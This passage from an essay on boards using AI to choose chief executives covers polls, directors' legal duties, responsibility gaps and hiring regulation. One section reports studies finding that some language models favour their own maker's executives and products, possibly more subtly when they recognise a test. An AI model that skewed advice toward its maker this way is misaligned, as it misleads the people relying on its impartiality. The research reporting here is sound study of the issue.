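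Canadians seem to make a similar distinction. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, describes them as cautious about handing executive jobs to algorithms. He expects wide acceptance of AI as an aid to decisions, but warns that if a company replaces its executives entirely, the damage to its reputation may outweigh the gains. In a study by the consultancy EY (2026), 72% of Canadians said that human oversight remains essential even when AI systems perform accurately, which suggests that better accuracy alone would not change their minds.

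The most relevant Canadian figures concern decisions about staff. Express Employment Professionals' *Canadian Companies and Employees Still Prefer the Human Touch Over AI* (2026) reports two polls from November 2025, one of 504 people who make hiring decisions and one of 502 adults in a survey of job seekers. Among the hiring managers, 65% wanted people involved in reviewing applications and choosing whom to interview, 71% in performance reviews and 70% in deciding whom to lay off. Job seekers gave similar answers on performance reviews (69%) and layoffs (67%). Express, which commissioned the polls, is a staffing firm and has an interest in keeping people involved in hiring.

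Americans also seem reluctant to work under AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 15% said they would take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, according to ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026). Chief executives are more enthusiastic about AI advice. In a survey reported by Mollman (2025), 89% thought AI could produce a better strategic plan than a member of their leadership team.

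Surveys like these can show whether people would accept a decision, but not whether it would be legitimate. An appointment is legitimate if the right people made it, within their authority and by a fair procedure, and if others can challenge it. The petition and the rise in Nvidia's share price show that many people welcomed Huang's return, but they are not evidence that the board reached its decision properly. A board can also follow every rule and still appoint someone the staff detest.

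Companies could also win acceptance by deception. Altman has suggested that he might remain the public face of a largely automated OpenAI. The Business Times compares this to a reversed Mechanical Turk, after the eighteenth-century chess machine that had a person hidden inside. A board could similarly follow a chatbot's choice and present it as its own. Employees might then accept the new leader in the false belief that the board had made the decision.

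Opposition to AI may fade as people get used to it. A board that objected to delegating the choice only because people would not accept it would then have no objection left, even though the directors' authority would be no easier to hand over than before.

### Asking ChatGPT who should lead OpenAI

A board should not let someone with a stake in an appointment influence it, at least without knowing about the stake and allowing for it. The company that makes a model shapes its answers, and sometimes has such a stake. In those cases the board should not let the model decide, and should be careful about asking its advice.

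If OpenAI's directors asked ChatGPT whether to keep their chief executive, who runs the company that trains it, their advice would come from a product controlled by the person they were judging. If Anthropic's directors asked ChatGPT who should lead Anthropic, the advice would come from the product of a competitor that would benefit from a weak appointment, and no sensible board would hire a search firm owned by its main rival.

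The available experiments suggest that the concern is real, although the effects vary between models. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match positive and negative words to the names of AI companies' chief executives, and varied which model each was told it was. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured Altman over Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 80% of its answers, compared with 67% when told it was a competing model. Against Sundar Pichai of Google, Altman's share fell from 38% to 9%. GPT-4o preferred Pichai in both cases, so reputation clearly mattered too.

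Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate candidates for a marketing job. Each candidate praised one model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. That gap is small, but it could decide between two close finalists. Across this test and two others on AI products, the models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity about 66% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral reduced this only to about 65%.

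Those models are old. More recently, Finke and Casper (*Corporate Loyalty*, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured whether each company's models were kinder about their own maker than about the others, after allowing for differences between stories and between models. A score of 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean the models were always entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to its rivals. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

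For all four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest and most capable model showed the least. This may mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found mixed results in a different task, forecasting whether an AI investment bubble would burst within five years. Three Claude models rated a burst less likely when the question mentioned investing in Anthropic than when it mentioned another company. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the question mentioned Google.

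This bias can arise without anyone intending it. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train its models to protect its reputation, cause the bias by accident, or produce a model that develops the tendency by itself. For a board, the cause matters less than how hard the bias is to detect. A score of 0.04 would be impossible to notice in one conversation, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure it.

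Human advisers have interests too. Search firms want repeat business, and investment banks like chief executives who make acquisitions. But a board can ask an adviser about conflicts, and different companies usually have different advisers, whereas the maker of a popular model could influence many boards at once. Using several models would help most companies but would be a poor solution for OpenAI, because nearly every leading model comes from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

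### If AI judged better than directors

If tests on hundreds of appointments showed that an AI system chose better chief executives than boards did, measured by outcomes the boards had set, some arguments against delegation would be weaker. Others would be unaffected because they do not depend on the system making mistakes.

| Argument | Advisory role | Deciding role | If AI judged better than directors |
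|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | For | For, if directors' changes make the result worse | Much stronger |
| Consistency | For | For, if the standard is fair | Still applies |
| Impartiality | For | For, if nobody behind the system has a stake | Still applies |
| Dissent | For | No bearing | Still supports a critic |
| Harm from refusal | For | For, if advice alone would lose much of the benefit | Much stronger |
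| Values | Against hidden value judgements | Against | Survives |
| Reasons | Against approval without review | Against | Survives in part |
| Claim to a human judge | Little bearing | Weakly against | Mostly fails |
| Acceptance | Little bearing, since people mostly accept AI as a tool | Against | May fade |
| Maker's influence | Against, where the maker has a stake | Against | Survives |

If the system were right more often than directors are, the argument from reasons would only partly hold. Directors could honestly defend their choice by citing the system's greater accuracy, just as doctors rely on some tests. But a rejected candidate would not learn from this what she lacked, and employees would not learn what the new leader was supposed to do.

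The maker's influence would remain a problem even if a system had a good record, because the maker could change the system before the next appointment. A better record would give the maker more influence, because boards that had come to trust the system might not check for changes.

Directors could try to answer the argument from values by settling their values first. They would agree on *w* and the company's other priorities, then bind themselves to appoint whomever the system ranked highest. The directors would still choose the company's aims, and this might work well in a routine succession. But they would have to foresee every value question that could arise. Few boards would have written down in advance how to weigh a founder's importance to the company against an unfinished investigation into a suspected foreign intelligence operation. When such a question comes up, somebody with the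 authority to set the company's aims has to be free to reconsider the ranking.

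## Who is responsible when an AI system shaped the choice

When a chief executive does serious damage, employees and shareholders ask who is responsible for the appointment. If the board followed an AI system's recommendation, the directors may blame the software, and its maker may reply that the directors chose to use it. Both could be partly right, because "responsible" can mean having caused an outcome, deserving blame for it, being legally liable for it, or having a duty to explain it.

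### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a chatbot confidently recommends a finalist called Lindqvist. The board appoints her, and two years later the company discovers that she has been hiding large losses.

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Could an AI system bear it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The outcome would have been different without it | Yes, if the board would otherwise have appointed someone else |
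| Being to blame | Doing wrong with enough knowledge and control, and without a good excuse | Probably not, and blaming it would achieve little |
| Being liable in law | Legal personality, and in practice some money to pay with | No, since nobody can sue it and it owns nothing |
| Owing an explanation | A duty to answer to the people affected | No, since it can write an explanation but has no duty to give a true one |

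People, too, often bear one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. A former colleague who honestly praised Lindqvist helped cause her appointment but did nothing wrong. A company may be liable for an employee's mistake that its directors could not have prevented. The board's chair owes shareholders an explanation even if the directors did their work well. So evidence that the chatbot changed the board's choice does not show who deserves blame for it.

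### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI systems can cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. This is the responsibility gap, a term Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied to machines that learn. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in light of them.

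With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets these conditions. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this no longer holds when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is to blame under traditional ideas of responsibility.

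The example of the lift applies only loosely to a chatbot, because the model behind it usually stays the same from one question to the next. But Matthias also points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people have to test it to find out. A director who asks a chatbot about Lindqvist is still in that position. OpenAI warns ChatGPT's users that it can make mistakes, but unlike an ordinary manual, this warning passes responsibility to users without giving them the description of the machine's behaviour that they would need to control it.

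Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias describes only one of four problems. They call his problem the culpability gap, and say that opaque software makes it harder for anyone to meet the usual conditions for blame, which are intention, foreseeability and control. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor does not know why a program reached the diagnosis she has just given a patient. A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation from a public body, which could happen at a state-owned fund such as Samruk-Kazyna. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system do not notice their duty to prevent harm, or do not act on it.

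Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also observe that companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI. When many people each contribute a little to a decision, each contribution may not look bad enough to blame anyone for. A search for a chief executive already involves a recruiter, a personnel department, a nominating committee and a full board, and using AI adds a software company and whoever wrote the instructions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can avoid blame have less reason to take care, and that victims are less likely to be compensated.

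### The board that appointed Lindqvist

Whether Lindqvist's appointment leaves a gap in responsibility depends mostly on what the directors could have found out. If her file contained a reference hinting at concealed losses in an earlier job, and the directors skipped it because the chatbot's answer sounded certain, they are to blame, because they controlled the choice and could easily have found out. If they read everything, telephoned her former colleagues and found nothing, only Lindqvist is to blame. The same would be true if a search consultant had recommended her, so the software creates no new problem. If the software's maker knew from its own tests that the system overrated candidates like her and kept quiet, the maker bears much of the blame.

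The difficult case is a fault that neither the directors nor the maker could have discovered with reasonable testing. The directors were free to choose the other finalist, but they did not know that the system was wrong about this one. Despite the apparent responsibility gap, they did know that the system could be wrong. If a system picks the better of two finalists 65% of the time and 100 boards follow it, about 35 will appoint the weaker candidate, and all 100 could have known that they were taking that risk. Matthias himself says that errors are an unavoidable feature of systems that learn by trial and error, which makes it easier to foresee that some mistakes will happen, but not which ones.

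A board that lets a chatbot choose its chief executive is relying on a tool with an unknown error rate, and the directors can easily find out before they start that the rate is unknown.

A footnote in Matthias's paper also suggests that boards are a poor example of his gap. He accepts that an expert who checked each diagnosis made by a lung cancer program could take responsibility for it, but he dismisses this solution because the program is meant for places that have no such expert. A board has several experienced people, paid advisers and only one appointment to check. Even so, a director can confirm that Lindqvist ran the division she claims to have run, but cannot confirm a forecast of how she will do in the new job.

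### Responsible for relying

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* describes how philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist and whether they would matter. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have enough different ways of holding one another responsible to deal with harms from AI. A common reply along these lines is that people who choose to rely on a system are responsible for that choice, even if they could not have predicted the system's particular mistake.

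This reply suits directors better than most users of AI, because nobody forces directors to join a board or consult a chatbot, and they can reject its advice. But the reply makes them responsible for taking a risk, which is not quite the same as being responsible for Lindqvist. If two boards follow the same untested system with the same lack of care, and only one happens to get an excellent leader, both seem equally to blame, though only the unlucky board will face angry shareholders. That judgement about blame doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

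The reply is weaker when directors do not know that software was involved. If a search firm used a program to remove most of the candidates and never mentioned it, the directors chose to rely on the firm, not the program. Still, they could have asked how the firm made its list, and by now most boards should think to ask.

Writing about medicine, Nyholm, Lang and a co-author accept that opaque AI creates gaps in responsibility. They propose that doctors and others close these gaps by voluntarily taking some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A board's chair could similarly announce, before the appointment, that the directors will answer for it whatever the software contributed. Employees and shareholders would then know whom to question. However, the directors who most want to avoid blame are the least likely to volunteer for it.

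John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option is terrible, letting a machine decide could spare people the guilt of choosing. A hospital with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice, but a board rarely does. Disappointing a loyal internal candidate is unpleasant, and appointing someone who will close a factory may be much worse, but directors accept such decisions when they take the job. Their discomfort is also useful, because it gives them a reason to check the evidence again before they vote.

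In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The operator protects the system much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. In a search for a chief executive, that person might be the personnel manager who uploaded the files, an employee who signs a ballot for a system like SKAI, or a director who received the software's 30-page comparison the night before the vote. The director could have voted no, but she had no time to find a good reason to. Directors are therefore responsible for relying on AI only to the extent that they had a real chance to do otherwise, and those who set the timetable deserve more of the blame than those who had to work to it.

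### What directors owe the company

Legal questions about responsibility are narrower than philosophical ones. A director has a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the company. Will (2026) explains in *Back to Basics* how this duty is understood under Delaware law. She is the judge who decided the Krafton case, but this address is about directors in general, not AI.

Loyalty means putting the company and its stockholders first. A chair who kept rewording a question until the chatbot recommended an old friend would breach it, even if the friend was a good candidate. Care concerns the process, not the result. Directors must engage with the issues and ask hard questions, and Will says courts look for serious failures in how they decided, not honest mistakes. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), for example, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of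 their company with too little preparation. The court did not need to find that the sale was a bad idea.

The business judgment rule follows from this. Anyone who sues has to give the judge a reason to doubt that the directors were loyal and careful. Without one, the case ends, even if the judge would have chosen differently. Will justifies the rule on the grounds that directors who faced a lawsuit over every failed bet would stop taking risks, and that judges are not experts in business.

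A Delaware court would therefore examine whether the directors had a personal interest in Lindqvist's appointment and whether they had informed themselves, not whether she was the better finalist. The chatbot would matter only as part of how they informed themselves. Using it would probably count in their favour if they interviewed both finalists, read the files and then had it look for objections, but it would count against them if they met for twenty minutes and adopted its answer.

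Delaware allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies have such a clause. So the directors who appointed Lindqvist could deserve blame but owe nothing, while the shareholders bear the loss. This is a different kind of responsibility gap, which Delaware created deliberately long before chatbots existed.

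Employees who lose their jobs because of the chief executive have even less protection, because directors, according to Delaware's guide, owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Will defends this focus, arguing that a board able to justify any decision by pointing to one group or another would be accountable to nobody. In her view, directors can serve other groups' interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders. A Delaware board that accepted a lower return to save 1,000 jobs would need to argue that stockholders would benefit in the long run.

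Courts are also lenient about how directors supervise the company after an appointment. Mojica's *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) imagines a board whose software flags only 40% of a company's possible illegal payments. The directors might still escape liability, because courts penalise a systematic failure to supervise, and having even a poor system may be enough to show that they did not fail in this way. The same reasoning could protect a board whose software missed Lindqvist's hidden losses, at least if the directors did not know how often the software failed.

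### Delegating and abdicating

Directors can delegate much of their work, but not the decisions that belong to them. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires every member of a board committee to be a director, so software, which cannot be a director, cannot sit on a nominating committee either. A company's charter can transfer some of the board's powers, but only to a "person or persons".

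It is harder to say when using a tool becomes abdication, but a sensible test is whether the directors remain able and willing to decide against it. A committee that has software sort 400 CVs and then reads a sample of the rejected ones has delegated some work. A board that promises to appoint whoever the software ranks first has given up the decision, even if it later holds a formal vote. Cowger (2023) argues in *Corporate Fiduciary Duty in the Age of Algorithms* that deferring to algorithms is improper delegation and that the business judgment rule should not protect it. No system has a long and well-tested record of choosing chief executives. If one did, deferring to it could be an informed decision, and Cowger's position might be too strict.

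In British law, section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". According to the Act's official notes, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others, by delegation or otherwise. *Oscars 2026*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, explains that directors may still rely on advice as long as they use their own judgement in deciding whether to follow it. A director who copies a chatbot's answer hasn't used any judgement. This is true even if software has no will to which anyone could submit, because section 173 itself mentions only the director's judgement.

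Directors do not breach the British duty if they act in a way that the company's constitution authorises, an exception that could matter more as AI improves. Shareholders could perhaps adopt a constitution under which the directors appoint whichever candidate a named system ranks highest, though nobody seems to have tried this. The directors would still owe a separate duty of care, so they could hardly appoint someone they knew to be a fraud.

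Australian law is similar in effect. Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". In the lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales says that AI is none of these (Bell, 2026). The law is less clear when directors delegate a task to an employee who then gives it to a chatbot. Directors are responsible for what the employee does unless they reasonably believed the employee was reliable and competent. Bell asks whether this means competent at the task, competent at using AI, or both.

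He mostly raises questions without answering them, because he may have to decide them in court. But he considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use Australia's business judgment rule. The rule protects a conscious decision, and the director must have their own rational belief that it serves the company. Choosing a chief executive is clearly an important matter that belongs specifically to the board, and he also cites a 2026 judgment, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, which held that directors cannot let management's advice replace their own attention to such matters.

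### Whether software counts as someone to rely on

Directors cannot investigate everything themselves, so Delaware law protects them when they rely on others. Section 141(e) of the statute "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects those who rely in good faith on information from any other person, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

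Mojica argues that an AI system fits none of these categories. It is not an officer, an employee, a committee, or an expert who can bear responsibility or explain the limits of its methods. Every case so far has involved information that people gathered and produced. "Any other person" presumably includes firms, since boards routinely rely on banks and lawyers, but software is neither a human being nor a legal person. A board could save a chatbot's ranking in its files and call it a company record, but a court would probably reject that argument.

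The protection may therefore depend on how the same recommendation reaches the board.

| Route to the directors | Whom they rely on | Likely position under section 141(e) |
|---|---|---|
| A director asks ChatGPT at home | Nobody | No protection |
| The head of personnel presents a report prepared with AI | An employee | Protection, if the directors rely on the report in good faith |
| A search firm presents a shortlist prepared with AI | An outside expert | Protection, if the board chose the firm carefully and reasonably trusts its competence |

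No court has confirmed this, and Mojica leaves open whether directors can rely on experts who rely on AI. Bell suggests that under Australia's equivalent rule, a director may need to believe that the expert is competent to use AI responsibly. Australian directors must also assess the advice independently, which Bell thinks is difficult when nobody can see the data or reasoning behind it.

If the courts take this view, boards will have a reason to receive the software's advice through a person rather than directly. This would be an improvement if that person checked the advice. If the person merely forwarded it, the directors would gain legal protection and the person would become what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for the software's mistakes.

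Losing the protection of section 141(e) would not make directors liable. They would still have the business judgment rule, and a court would look at everything they did to inform themselves. Directors already use spreadsheets without special protection. Langenbucher (2024) notes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that courts have always assumed that directors "own" a decision they reach with a technical tool, as long as the tool is up to standard and they use it properly. Courts expect more engagement when directors rely on human experts.

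German courts expect the most of directors. In a leading case that Langenbucher describes, executives followed a plan for raising capital from a member of the supervisory board, whose law firm was also working on it. The plan turned out to be illegal. The court rejected the executives' defence that they had trusted the lawyer, and said that directors must check for themselves whether an expert's opinion is plausible. In Lindqvist's case, the directors would have to compare the recommendation with what they knew of her and of the business.

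Langenbucher argues that AI is neither an ordinary tool nor an expert. A director can ask an expert why something matters and judge the answer against her own experience. A system that finds patterns in data may be unable to give a causal reason, and even a list of the factors it used can look convincing when the mistake is somewhere else. In one of her examples, which is very close to choosing a chief executive, a board is uneasy about the person an AI system suggests for a vacant seat but appoints that person because it trusts the system's judgment over its own. Langenbucher asks whether this decision is the directors' own. She gives no firm answer but suggests that courts should look at how much of the core decision the board delegated.

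Langenbucher's argument is strongest for statistical models that produce only a score. A director can question a chatbot at length, and her claim that this is not a real conversation matters less if the answers lead to facts the director can check. But chatbots do not reliably explain how they reached a choice, so the plausibility check would have to cover the evidence about the candidate as well as the quality of the explanation. The uneasy directors in her example could pass such a check by finding out what was bothering them. If they kept quiet and deferred, it would be hard to call the decision theirs.

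### Software as a shadow director

British and Australian law also cover shadow directors, people who do not sit on a board but whose instructions or wishes its directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director can owe some of a director's duties. If a board appointed and dismissed executives on a chatbot's advice year after year, the chatbot would seem to fit this description.

Bell says an AI system can't be a shadow director under Australian law. A company can be one because the law treats it as a person, but the law doesn't treat AI that way. He questions whether this makes sense, since the rule is meant to catch those with real influence over a company, other than professional advisers, and a bot might have a great deal. If the law did include software, somebody would have to answer for it, and Bell asks whether that should be the company that supplied the system, the company that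 used it, or both. He thinks it may matter whether the user could configure the system and choose its data.

A more realistic candidate is a person who uses the software to control the board. Suppose a large shareholder writes the system's instructions, selects the documents it uses, and knows that the directors always follow its recommendations. The directors would in effect be following the shareholder's wishes. A court could perhaps treat the shareholder as the shadow director without deciding the legal status of AI. The supplier of a general chatbot would be a much less likely target, since it usually does not know which company its user is asking about.

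### When not asking could be a fault

Directors might also be at fault for ignoring AI. They are required to inform themselves before they decide, and Helleringer and Möslein (2025) argue in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* that a decision made without AI may no longer count as reasonably informed. They expect boards to find it harder to justify not using AI as it becomes cheaper, more accurate and more common, and they call this expected change the "AI judgment rule". Courts might even expect directors to use AI to correct familiar biases, such as looking for evidence that supports what they already believe.

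The argument has a sound basis, because what counts as reasonably available information changes with technology. A board that never searched the internet for a finalist's name would look careless today, though it would not have in 1985. But Helleringer and Möslein's main example of AI's superiority is Coca-Cola's marketing, and a company can see whether a campaign has worked much sooner than a board can see whether it chose the right chief executive.

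They recognise this limit, and mention the hiring of executives as a case where predictions are weak. They cite research in which 70% of the variation in performance remained unexplained, and conclude that such decisions need some other basis. The conclusion may be right, but the figure is poor support for it. If a forecast explains the other 30%, its correlation with performance is √0.30, or about 0.55, which is higher than either formulas or experts achieved for ordinary jobs in Kuncel and colleagues' studies. If a tool predicted chief executives' performance that well, a board would need a good reason to ignore it. A better reason to doubt that boards have a duty to use such forecasts is that nobody has shown they work for chief executives.

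Bell thinks directors may increasingly benefit from asking whether they should have consulted AI, especially when a decision involves large amounts of data, but he considers it too prescriptive to require them to use AI to search everything on the internet. Directors need enough reliable information to decide, and they often have little time. Delaware's courts have also said that how much information to gather is a business judgment, although Helleringer and Möslein point out that judges still enforce a minimum.

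Directors could therefore be at fault for relying on AI too much or for using it too little, as Cowger warns. A board can avoid both faults by consulting a system without treating its advice as binding. But a nervous board may find it easiest to buy a well-known product and follow its advice, hoping that this will protect it from either charge.

The first successful claim is more likely to concern a missed fact than a missed forecast. Suppose a Swedish newspaper had reported six years earlier that auditors questioned Lindqvist's accounts. The directors read only English and never looked, but a chatbot with web search would have found and translated the article in a minute. A shareholder could argue that this information was material and reasonably available to them. The directors could answer that they had hired a reputable search firm to check her background, and section 141(e) might well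 protect them. If they had relied only on their own impressions of her, their defence would be much weaker.

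## What a board would have to do to stay accountable

A board that uses an AI system to choose a chief executive may have to explain the choice to shareholders if the appointment fails, and to the losing candidates even if it succeeds. To explain it honestly, the directors must know what the software contributed, have records that prove it, and have their own reasons for the choice. The law already requires some of this and lawyers recommend other parts, but several of the most useful safeguards are only proposals.

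### Hiring law and the top job

Legislators wrote most hiring rules for companies that sort large numbers of applicants, and the rules seldom mention chief executives. The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. The software's makers will have to test and document it, and employers will have to have competent people oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates about it. An amendment in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

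The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat recruitment as starting with informal approaches made before any formal procedure, which is how many executive searches begin. Under the draft, software that searches professional sites and produces a shortlist is high-risk, and so is software that turns a background check into a risk score. Such software only has to influence the decision appreciably, not make it, and adding a human reviewer does not change its classification.

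It is less clear whether the Act covers the hiring of a chief executive. The Commission starts from the courts' definition of a worker, someone who works under another's direction for pay, and says that the Act applies more broadly. It cites *Balkaya* (2015), which treated a German company's managing director as a worker. But the management board of a large German company runs it on its own responsibility. The Commission classes recruitment software as high-risk first because hiring decisions can shape people's careers and livelihoods, which is also true for finalists for the top job. It also cites employers' much greater power relative to applicants, but this reason fits those finalists poorly. A cautious board would assume that the Act applies.

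A general chatbot is harder to classify, because a system's risk class depends on the purpose its maker intends. ChatGPT does not become high-risk merely because a director could use it for hiring. But if a company gives a general system a high-risk purpose, the Act can treat the company as the system's maker, with all the maker's duties. It is unclear whether uploading three CVs and asking ChatGPT who should lead the company counts as giving it such a purpose.

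The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already protects executives like anyone else. Its Article 22 restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. A company may still make them if the candidate explicitly consents or if a contract with her requires it, but she can then state her case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The rule can apply even when a person signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a search firm's score could be the decision if the nominating committee never considers candidates below the cut-off.

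California's privacy regulations cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring, and businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations do not apply if someone who understands the output considers it alongside other evidence and has the authority to change the decision. California's employment regulations have applied discrimination law to automated hiring tools since October 2025, and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years.

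From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will apply to any AI output that is more than a trivial factor in a hiring decision and affects the result, even if people make the decision. It exempts tools that only summarise, organise or translate, so it doesn't cover an AI used as a clerk but usually covers one used as an analyst or recommender. General chatbots are exempt only if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A director who asks ChatGPT to rank the finalists would struggle to claim that exemption.

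The act protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone whom a company considers for an opportunity there. American chief executives are usually employees, so they are probably covered, but a Colorado resident whom a recruiter has quietly listed for a job in Texas may not count as an applicant. The start date is also somewhat uncertain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the state finishing its detailed rules in time, although the act sets no such condition. A federal task force is looking for state AI laws to challenge.

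Discrimination law also applies, and *Mobley v. Workday* may settle how far it covers the makers of hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the personnel software company Workday in 2023 over its screening of applicants. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court would not treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be the agent of employers who had delegated to it the task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the judge let people aged 40 or over pursue a nationwide claim. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated, and Workday argues, according to HR Dive, that federal age law does not let applicants sue over a tool's unequal effects.

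Most candidates for chief executive are over 40, so federal age discrimination law protects them, although it lets companies force many senior executives to retire at 65. A discrimination claim would be easier to prove for the long list than for the finalists. Three finalists are too few to show a pattern, but a search firm's software may have scored hundreds of people for dozens of companies. Under Mobley's theory, the software's maker could be liable as well as the company.

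### Explaining a rejection

Colorado's act requires a fuller explanation from a board than the other hiring rules do. Within 30 days of turning someone down, the company must describe the software's role in plain language. It must also offer a review by a person, if that is commercially reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed in August, would require the explanation to include the main reasons and any score. In one example, an employer tells a candidate that the system's score counted equally with her interviewers' scores. A company that cannot explain how the system influenced the decision would break the law.

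A board required to explain its choice of chief executive would have a serious problem if it relied on a chatbot's ranking. It could describe the files it supplied, the question it asked and the weight it gave the answer, but it could not reliably say why the model preferred one finalist. A weighted sum of candidates' scores would easily meet the requirement, because the board could show how each score affected the result. The requirement therefore favours using chatbots to find facts and objections, which directors can check and explain themselves.

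The proposed rules could also expose a secret search. If software screened out a serving chief executive who didn't know about the vacancy, the company might have to tell her in writing, revealing that it was looking for a new leader. If she asked, the company would have to name every source of the personal data the software used, including perhaps a former colleague who gave a confidential reference. The act protects trade secrets and information that other laws keep confidential, but a succession plan may be neither. The board should also offer the runner-up a review before voting, since few boards would dismiss a new chief executive to reconsider her.

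### Who can read the prompts

American courts can often order a company to hand over its conversations with a chatbot, even though they feel private. The two main exceptions are confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice and material prepared for a lawsuit, known as "work product".

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read about 31 seized documents recording an executive's chats with Claude. Bradley Heppner, who was charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on users' chats and disclose them to the authorities, and that Heppner had acted on his own. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have counted as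 their agent.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal court in Michigan took a different view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, was suing for employment discrimination, and the defendants wanted all records of their use of AI in the case. Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* explains that the court refused because the records were marginally relevant at most, the request was disproportionate, and the material was work product anyway. The court saw ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as showing the work to an opponent.

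In June a Texas court protected most of an executive's ChatGPT conversations about his own lawsuit, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. The Texas Lawbook attributes the difference from *Heppner* to the two courts' work-product rules. But the Texas judge also ordered the executive to identify every document produced in the case that he had put into ChatGPT, according to ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026).

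Even the friendlier rulings would seldom help a board, because they protect people who are preparing for a lawsuit. Comparing finalists is ordinary business, and Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (2026) warns that neither exception generally covers AI content used for business decisions. Directors should assume that a rejected candidate's lawyer may read their prompts aloud. That assumption would discourage a chair from asking for "someone younger", but it could also discourage directors from expressing honest doubts about a favourite.

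People could also be tempted to delete their chats. In the Krafton dispute, the studio's former shareholders asked the court to order Krafton to produce Changhan Kim's original queries, and the company replied that they no longer existed. Potomac Law reports that the other side may also have deleted some chats. On the day Krafton dismissed the studio's leaders, Charlie Cleveland suggested that his colleagues check their company ChatGPT accounts for anything incriminating. Kobre & Kim's *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* (2026) warns that selective deletion may worsen a company's position.

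American companies must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Van Ness Feldman advises them to save chat histories, relevant prompts and replies, and any AI-written analysis that reached decision-makers, and to turn off automatic deletion. For a search, a useful record would also include the standing instructions, the files in the order the model received them, the model's version and the name of whoever asked. The record can leave out trivial requests, such as rewording an email, but it should include unwelcome answers so that a committee can't ask 20 times and keep only the reply it liked.

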